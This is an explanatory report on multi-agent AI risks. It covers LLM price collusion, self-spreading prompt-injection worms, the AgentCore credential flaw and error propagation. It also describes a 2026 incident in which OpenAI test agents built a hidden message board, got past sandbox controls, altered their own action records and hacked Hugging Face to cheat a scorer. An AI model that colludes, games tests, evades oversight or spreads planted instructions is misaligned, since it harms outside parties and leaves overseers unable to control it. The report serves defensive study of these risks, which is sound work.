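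The group orders failed because the agent placing the order often had not received the special request in time. Someone had sent it the request in at least 94% of cases, but in only 47% to 67% had the software added the request to the agent's input before the order was placed. The researchers reran failed orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns met the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

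These fixes take little effort, but each suits a particular setting and needs someone with the authority to impose it. A research group can appoint a lead agent, for example, but nobody can do so for agents that meet on the open internet.

### Keeping prices high

Competing firms are not supposed to coordinate their prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would keep prices high without being told to. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not exchange messages.

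In the simplest version of the market, each unit costs 1 to make, and the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units at price p₁ when its competitor charges p₂. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. If each firm sets its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 per round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But if one firm then cut its price to 1.60 and the other did not respond, the first would earn about 41 and the other about 17. High prices are therefore unstable unless each firm expects the other to retaliate against a cut.

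Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts, neither of which told the agents to collude. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and it produced profits close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor, and it led to lower prices than the first.

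The agents rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, but when they did, they nearly always described them as something to avoid. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers restarted the sessions from early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Because the researchers changed only the notes, this is stronger evidence that the concern affected prices than the agents' own explanations are.

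Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4, and when the two firms used different pricing agents. Anthropic put three to eight Claude agents in a similar market. When the agents had a private channel, one offered in the first round to "coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices alone is weak evidence of collusion, since competitors with the same costs may also end up at the same price. Fish and colleagues' result is more convincing because they could compare the agents' prices with the competitive price.

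Agents can also avoid competing with one another by dividing a market between them. Agents did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to sell.

None of these experiments shows that language models have raised prices in a real market. But Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative AI pricing tools.

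### Agents that shop and bargain

Shopping agents could help customers by questioning many more businesses than a person has time to contact. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test this. Customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for what they chose.

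The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search worked perfectly, and they did much worse in larger markets. Whichever model they ran on, the agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies an advantage 10 to 30 times that of better offers. If real shopping agents did the same, a business would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what it sells.

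Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week market for real belongings at the company's San Francisco office. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, with a budget of $100 per person, then haggled on Slack and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

In an Anthropic marketplace experiment, some people's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others' ran on the weaker Haiku 4.5. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average deal was roughly $22, so the seller's advantage was about an eighth of the price. People with the weaker agent were mostly satisfied and did not clearly notice that they were doing worse, so satisfaction is a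 poor measure of how well an agent bargained.

### Teams built to cooperate

In the markets, the agents' users had opposing interests. When agents share a goal, adding more can help but often doesn't. Paliskara and colleagues cite several studies of such teams. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams can fail in many ways that a single agent cannot. Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one agent often does as well as a team of copies of the same model. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in Google's work on when teams help, compared 260 set-ups and found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. Each step of such a task needs the result of the previous one, so a team has little to do in parallel and can lose information at each handover between agents.

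Teams have done much better on large projects that they could divide up and check. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The compiler cost $20,000, had 100,000 lines and could build the Linux operating system, a demanding test with a clear result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

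Anthropic's best-documented success with a group of agents is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to formalise Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, that is, to write it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step.

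One agent led the team and 999 helped. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, with the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from an earlier formalisation. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no internet access. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the team's actions separately. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

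The task was manageable mainly because the agents did not have to trust one another. A grader checked each submitted proof in Lean, so other agents could build on an accepted result without rereading it. The game experiment had no such check, because no program could test whether a change made the game more enjoyable. The proof agents also shared one goal, could follow a route that mathematicians had already worked out, and could prove many statements in parallel.

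However, automatic checking was not enough to keep the agents coordinated. Anthropic had first formalised the theorem in August, with dozens of agents working for 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several early attempts failed because the agents, although already writing in Lean, lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which, so an agent could see what to prove next.

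The team of 1,000 used an ordinary database instead of that platform. It also used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. Some of this improvement probably came from the earlier results the team started with.

Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not that its final statement means what people think it does. For the first version, another program confirmed that the statement matched the standard one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran the checking tool himself.

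Large teams of agents can also overload the hardware and software they use. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The coding company Cursor built a new system for tracking changes because existing tools could not keep up with hundreds of agents.

The Fermat team's safety controls suited its work because proving a theorem doesn't require email, a payment card or internet access. An agent that collects quotes from roofing firms could not do its job in the same sandbox. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large team can work productively in isolation, but weak evidence about teams that must deal with outsiders.

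### How far the results carry over

Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the rates it reports. Paliskara and colleagues designed scenarios in which users competed for something scarce, so their results do not show how often shared calendars or orders go wrong in ordinary life. But the coordinator faced the same scarcity and did better, which is evidence that dividing the work among separate agents caused some of the failures. The counts of interference without consent are less certain, because a Claude model judged the cases and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

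Project Deal was the only one of these experiments on conflict and markets in which real people lost anything, and Anthropic supplied the money there. Real users would probably notice a lost appointment or a disabled account and step in, which would end some conflicts sooner than in the experiments. They would be less likely to notice high prices.

Most of the groups also consisted of copies of one model, often Claude. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior because they will have different instructions, histories and models. But Fish and colleagues' test with different pricing agents suggests that variety alone will not prevent collusion.

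The runs were also short. Agents fighting over a server for four hours have no reputation to protect, whereas companies that trade for years can refuse to deal with an agent that cheated them. Longer runs could also lead to worse behaviour, because the pricing agents kept prices high by responding to each other's past behaviour.

The agents may also have suspected they were being tested, as newer Claude models did in the simulation of one of Anthropic's hacking incidents. If so, they might have sabotaged one another more freely because nobody would be hurt, or made peace because they expected someone to be watching. Mythos 5 might therefore make truces more or less often at a real company than the 98% rate in the experiment.

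The results also become outdated quickly. Agents on Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 behaved so differently on the shared server that an average across models would be little help to someone choosing a model today. The finding of high prices has held for longer, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Repeating the experiments for each new model is expensive. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once, with a team on Opus 5, takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which most researchers cannot afford. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic or from researchers it supports. Anthropic has published many unflattering results about its own models, but few outsiders have the resources to check them.

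Evidence from outside the laboratory is also starting to appear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three real incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents coordinated to hack another company.

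## How does a hijacking or an error spread from one agent to others?

The groups' problems in those experiments came mostly from conflicting orders or poor coordination. Connecting agents also gives an attacker more to gain, because someone who hijacks one, for example with hidden text on a web page, may be able to reach the rest. A mistake can spread the same way.

One way a hijacking or an error spreads is through messages, because one agent's output becomes another agent's input, and the second model reads it like any other text. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), agents typically trust each other's messages, and nothing filters them. Suppose the school divides its work among several agents, and the one that opens the roofing firm's PDF has no access to email. If that agent repeats the hidden paragraph in its summary, the agent that sends the school's email may still act on the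 paragraph.

A hijacking or an error can also spread through something the agents share, such as credentials, memory, a code package or a platform, even if the second agent never receives a message. The altered version of Cline, for instance, was downloaded about 4,000 times through ordinary software distribution. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes how Amazon's platform for agents includes a central registry of tools that many agents in an organisation can use. A malicious tool description in that registry could reach all of those agents.

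### A simple model of contagion

Text that makes an agent pass the same text on can spread like a disease, so the simplest model of an epidemic is a reasonable place to start. Suppose each hijacked agent sends the text to *c* others, and each of those obeys it and passes it on with probability *p*. One hijacked agent then produces, on average,

R = c × p

more. Those produce R² in the next generation, and the expected total after *n* generations is 1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ.

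If each hijacked agent contacts 20 others and has a 10% chance of hijacking each one, it hijacks two more on average (R = 2). The expected number of new hijackings then doubles each generation, and the expected total passes 2,000 after ten generations. If the chance is 4%, R is 0.8, and an outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

| Chance of hijacking each contact (20 contacts) | R | Expected total after ten generations |
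|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2,047 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 32 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

A defence that cuts the success rate from 10% to 4% would stop this outbreak, because it brings R below 1. The same defence would look mediocre in an ordinary hijacking test, because two-fifths of the attacks that succeeded before would still succeed. Reducing each agent's contacts from 20 to eight would also bring R below 1, without making any model more resistant.

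These are averages, and chance matters a lot at the start. Even when R is 2, about 18% of outbreaks die out on their own if the 20 contacts respond independently. A large outbreak also slows eventually because fewer agents are left to hijack.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part. Suppose 25 companies each use a different model, and a planted text always works on one model and never on the other 24. The average success rate is 4%, which looks safe. But if agents communicate mainly with others running the same model, R is 20 inside the company that uses the vulnerable model.

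In the model, every agent also has the same number of contacts and the text never changes. Real agents summarise and paraphrase the text, which can remove the instruction to copy it, though an attacker can rewrite the text so that the instruction survives. The model is not useful for analysing shared credentials, which can expose every agent at once.

### Self-copying prompts

In 2024, researchers built the first hijacking attacks that spread from one AI agent to another. Cohen and colleagues' worm, Morris II, took over one user's AI assistant and spread to other users, for instance by email. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied the same kind of spread among agents that work together.

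The planted prompt told an agent to drop its task, carry out a new one suited to its tools, and copy the prompt into its output. In one test of data theft, an agent that read documents passed the prompt to an agent with access to a database. That agent added private records and passed everything to a third agent, which could write code to send the records out. No single agent had the access needed for the whole theft.

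Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. In that case, a planted prompt without the copying instruction did not spread easily beyond the second agent.

Lee and Tiwari report that OpenAI's GPT-4o ignored 66% of the self-copying attacks, while the older GPT-3.5 ignored only 9%. But systems running GPT-3.5 withstood the attacks better overall, because an agent has to be fairly competent to spread an infection, and GPT-3.5 often garbled the prompt or failed to carry it out.

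They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs and talked. One agent in each town started out infected. The prompt reached every agent in a town of 10 after 4.7 turns on average, and every agent in a town of 50 after about 11. The spread was roughly exponential at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

Those results depended on the prompt staying in the agents' memory. The software gave each agent only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and the prompt manipulated the importance score. Without that manipulation, the infection soon disappeared. Forgetting works like reducing contact between agents, because an agent that has lost the text stops passing it on.

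The 2024 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the best models resist planted instructions much better than GPT-4o did. Anthropic reported that adaptive attacks on coding agents running Mythos 5 succeeded 0.41% of the time. Taken at face value, that rate would give an R of only 0.08 with 20 contacts. But the test did not measure whether an agent passed the attack on, and many agents run on weaker models.

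In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied three open-source agent frameworks that people use in practice, rather than simulated towns. These frameworks load some stored files, such as lists of pending tasks, into the model's input on a schedule. If an agent saves an attacker's text in one of these files, it will read the text again. If it then posts the text in a channel it shares with other agents, they can save it too.

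In a controlled setting, a text designed to keep its effect when agents summarised it passed from agent to agent three times, across different frameworks. It did not need adjustment, and nobody had to click on anything. Agents with few permissions also got more powerful agents to act for them.

Zha and Wang found 31 places in the three frameworks where text could persist in this way. In 26 of them, the software later put the text in the user's prompt, where models were more likely to obey it. They describe compliance only as "high" there and "lower" elsewhere, and leave detailed measurements for a later version. Their work is good evidence that such a worm is possible on current software, but it doesn't provide a value of *p* for predicting how far one would spread.

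### Moltbook, where agents read one another's posts

A worm would have far more than 20 contacts on a social network for agents. On Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, agents post, comment and vote much as people do on the discussion site Reddit. It had over two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026).

Text could in principle spread quickly through most of Moltbook. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites Williams and Ferdinand's finding that nearly all active agents became connected within a day. However, the agents mostly broadcast, and they replied to each other far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky.

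Attention was also very uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. This suggests that most hijacked agents would reach almost no other agents while a few would reach many, although upvotes don't directly measure readership. Even at a success rate of 0.41%, a post that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 41 of them.

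*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes attackers getting around Moltbook's agent verification to run spam campaigns and plant instructions in posts. This contradicts the claim in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that no human users took part. Human involvement also makes Moltbook hard to interpret as an experiment. People write the files that define an agent's beliefs and manner, so a harmful post may simply be what its owner told it to write.

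To show that a hijacking spread between agents, an investigator would have to establish that an agent read the planted text, changed its behaviour and then passed the text on. A planted instruction on the site is evidence of an attempted hijacking, but even many similar posts would not prove that a hijacking had spread, because one person may have posted them all or many owners may have given their agents similar orders.

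Moltbook's clearest security failure involved a shared database. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites reports that the database was exposed, revealing 1.5 million API keys, which are passwords for programs, and letting anyone take control of any agent on the site. An attacker with that access could hijack agents without manipulating their models.

### One hijacked agent on Amazon's platform

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs agents for other companies, had the same kind of weakness. On 8 October 2026, the security company Zenity announced that one prompt could have taken over every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region.

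Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, explains the permissions at fault. Each agent acts under a role, which determines what its credentials allow. The role that AWS attached by default covered far more than the agent's own resources:

- It let an agent find the other agents in the region and download their code.
- It let an agent start internal agents that the public was never meant to reach, and read private conversations with their users.
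- It let an agent change other agents' memories and retrieve stored passwords for outside services.

An attacker could obtain these credentials by chatting with a single public agent, such as a customer service bot, and then use them from another computer. Hijacking that one agent would therefore expose the code and conversations of all the internal agents, even if they were excellent at resisting planted instructions.

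The stolen credentials expired within hours, but changes to memory lasted. Zenity's researchers wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory so that those agents would fetch and follow new instructions before every reply. Users would have kept talking to what looked like their company's trusted agent.

Zenity and AWS disagree about whether this was a flaw. Zenity's researchers wrote that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". An AWS spokesperson called what they had found "expected and documented behavior".

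AWS had documented part of it. In November 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported similarly broad roles that came from a toolkit AWS offers for setting up AgentCore agents. AWS then added a warning that the default roles were for development and testing, and its security team told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". A customer who followed that advice and wrote a narrow role for each agent would have confined the damage to the hijacked agent.

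But people often keep defaults, especially in products that appeal because they are quick to set up. Zenity reported the default role's broad permissions to AWS on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS made the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents, but Zenity found the permissions unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had narrowed the role so that an agent with it could no longer start other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve passwords from AWS's main password store.

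Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the method by real attackers. Zenity and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection for agents on this platform, so they benefit from the publicity. But AWS itself confirmed the central point when it told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles did not follow the principle of least privilege.

### How plain errors travel

An error can spread without an attacker or an instruction to copy itself. Suppose one of the school's agents reads a firm's quote of £14,800, overlooks a note that the price excludes tax, and enters the figure in the spreadsheet as the full cost. A second agent compares the three prices and names that firm as the cheapest. A third drafts a letter to the school's governors and cites the spreadsheet as its source.

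Each agent after the first has done its job correctly. The figure has also become more convincing, because a spreadsheet cell looks more certain than a line in a PDF with a note beneath it. If another agent later checks the price by searching the school's files, it will find the same number in the spreadsheet, the comparison and the letter. It may count these as three sources that agree, although all three come from one misreading.

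Filters against hijacking will not catch a wrong price, because it does not look like an attack. For the same reason, the next agent is much more likely to accept a plausible error than a planted command. The error usually stops spreading when nobody needs the price any more. With long-term memory, it can keep spreading, because an agent can retrieve the wrong price for next year's budget.

An agent's error can spread through a person. At Meta, an employee followed inaccurate information that an AI agent had posted, and engineers then had access to a large amount of company and user data they were not authorised to see. Nobody discovered this for nearly two hours. Meta said it would not have happened if the employee had known better or made other checks. That is probably true, but people and agents rely on earlier work so that they don't have to repeat the checks.

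The best protection is to keep each claim linked to its original source and have a later agent reopen that source before anything important depends on the claim. In the school's case, a second agent would find the note about tax if it opened the PDF, but not if it reviewed only the spreadsheet. Few office tasks have an automatic check like the one the Fermat team relied on.

### Keeping agents apart

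Giving each agent its own credentials addresses the AgentCore problem most directly. Spcnet.it recommends giving each agent a role that allows access only to the resources the agent needs and does not let it find or start other agents.

To help with this, AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) describes another AWS tool, Greenlight, which uses formal logic to check what agents' access controls allow. Such a check could flag an overly broad role before anyone exploits it, if the deployer has specified what the role should not allow.

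Isolation also means limiting which agents can exchange messages and share memory. If the school's document reader can pass on only three prices, it cannot pass on a hidden paragraph, but it also cannot pass on a useful detail nobody planned for, such as a firm's warning that the roof contains asbestos.

Agents that need to exchange free text should treat one another's messages as untrusted. Lee and Tiwari tested a marker on each agent's output that let the next agent tell it from a user's request. Neither the marker nor any other defence they tried was enough by itself, but combinations worked well against their attacks. Nasr and colleagues later defeated similar labels with attacks adapted to them, so that result calls for caution.

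Rules enforced by software outside the model, such as a list of approved payees, are more dependable. Zha and Wang propose such rules for agents with stored files. Their software tracks text that an attacker may have influenced, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and removes an agent's riskiest abilities after the agent reads outside material.

They prove that a worm cannot spread through stored files under these rules, provided the software keeps its labels on suspect text even after an agent rewords it. The proof doesn't cover a platform that gives one agent the credentials to all the others.

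To clean up, the operator has to stop the first agent and replace its passwords. The operator also has to check the memory and task files of every agent the first one could reach, because one remaining copy of the text can start the spread again.

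## What did OpenAI's agents do in the Hugging Face incident?

Harmful behaviour can also spread among agents without an attacker planting anything. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, but the agents had found a way to leave messages for one another.

### From notes to a break-in

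The agents left the messages in Artifactory, a program that stores ready-made software. OpenAI's agents often had no direct internet access during training or tests, so they fetched the software they needed from a copy of Artifactory inside the company. Many of them shared that copy and the same credentials for using it.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the exchange to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. While looking for a workaround, the agent happened to write a file to Artifactory. Four days later another agent, whose task depended on a missing protein file, left a note there asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents came across such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

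One staff team noticed the message board on 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports. OpenAI investigated, fixed the flaw the agents had been exploiting, and switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which erased the agents' messages. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognise the messages' significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way to use Artifactory as a message board.

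OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives a model a program with a known flaw, which the model must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once. Late on 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

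On 10 July an agent found credentials for Hugging Face accounts left exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day it obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents switched to attacking the company. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

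Over these months, agents also got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and out of OpenAI's internal systems. Some altered small parts of the records of their own actions.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI then realised that the intruder was its own agents. It said so publicly on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026).

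### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off.

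Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon found a way to determine the right flag for any task without exploiting the intended flaw. They held these flags back because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not running such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

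The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more. The same records could have served both purposes, so the evidence does not settle which mattered more. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and harming Hugging Face was a means of doing so.

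### Division of labour

One agent became the main coordinator of the effort to fool the scorer. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board but a much larger budget, so the older agent sent it notes and handed over the work. The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents took over coordination during the attack itself, and many specialised in one part of it.

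Some agents looked for others whose budgets were nearly used up and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but give the other agents information. Several volunteers crashed as a result.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could post a "hold" to stop others from changing something, or a "veto" to block a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

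Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time. The group did not achieve its main aim, a general way to fool the scorer, during the period the researchers studied. Still, these agents cooperated without being asked to, while some teams in laboratory experiments struggled to work together even when instructed to.

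### Why agents joined an attack they knew was out of bounds

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", even when this didn't help with their own task. Some may have treated other agents' messages as instructions. Disapproval rarely changed what they did. One agent called the activity malicious and didn't take part. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but an agent on the board, apparently the same one that had posted the stolen Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering.

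A search of the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

OpenAI believes that training contributed. It trains models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it found that some had learned to improvise other ways to communicate when the tool was off. Training had also rewarded some cheating, because agents that got the right answer by forbidden means still scored well. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own review.

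### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read began on 7 July or later. Their findings therefore do not cover how the notes began in May, the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators found no sign that the analyzing agents had lied, but they could not rule it out.

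Some findings depend more than others on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The figure of 1,200 agents comes mainly from a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing, and the findings about motives depend on it even more.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings, and it did so, for instance to withhold details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators say that, apart from the gaps they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

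OpenAI did cooperate with the investigators. The first set of records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but when the investigators pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a set that covered more than 90%.

### No outside attacker

The agents read and acted on messages from unfamiliar senders, which were other OpenAI agents taking the same test. This resembles how an agent acts on planted text, but nobody had hijacked these agents, so a filter for an attacker's instructions would have been checking for the wrong kind of message.

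The incident is most relevant to the risks of interaction among agents. It was collusion, as Hammond and colleagues define it, because the agents cooperated where OpenAI wanted them to work separately. The incident also shows how little an organisation may know about its own agents. OpenAI had built the models, written their instructions and recorded their reasoning, yet it needed Hugging Face's help to work out what they had done.

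The agents ran unattended for days, but OpenAI was still able to stop them. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and had halted all use of the research model by 25 July.

### An ordinary error or a general risk?

Many commentators saw the incident as a badly run test. In July, Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" and pointed out that ExploitGym agents are built to get around network restrictions and break into servers. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* cites security researchers who considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and preventable. ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, relays Dr. Khlaaf's objection that words like "rogue" and "loss of control" falsely imply that the machine has a will.

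OpenAI partly agrees. It calls the case an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The tests also ran without the safeguards in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the standard instructions and software from one of those products cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%.

The test had real faults, most of them mundane: shared credentials, broken tasks and warnings that nobody followed up. But Newport wrote before OpenAI disclosed the message board. His argument explains why one agent in a hacking test might attack a server, but not why hundreds of agents with separate tasks would pool their work. The unusual nature of the test can't explain the first notes either, because they came from agents working on a spreadsheet and a protein file. Wijk and colleagues say that agents from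 other companies have also improvised message boards.

The attack does not seem to have required an exceptional model. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, abstatisticalconsulting argues that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown enough hacking ability to carry it out.

The risk may be general because it grows with how long agents work and how many are running. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work. With more agents, it is also more likely that one will start a board, which all the others can then find. Small chances add up, as they do with repeated hijacking attempts. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Making each agent 100 times less likely to start one would reduce that to about 2%, but running 100 times as many agents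 would bring it back to about 86%.

Those probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for agents in ordinary use. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the July tests never used the main board, though many may not have found it. The incident shows that persistent agents can organise themselves and do serious harm without being told to, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will.

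OpenAI has an interest in how people understand the case. Lawfare observes that OpenAI's apology also advertised the power of its models. Platformer rejects the stronger claim that the whole incident was marketing, because OpenAI's agents had hacked a partner and the company took days to notice. OpenAI's account includes the two warnings it failed to act on, which is further evidence against that claim.

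Both readings support isolating agents from one another and watching them more closely. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But responders had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.
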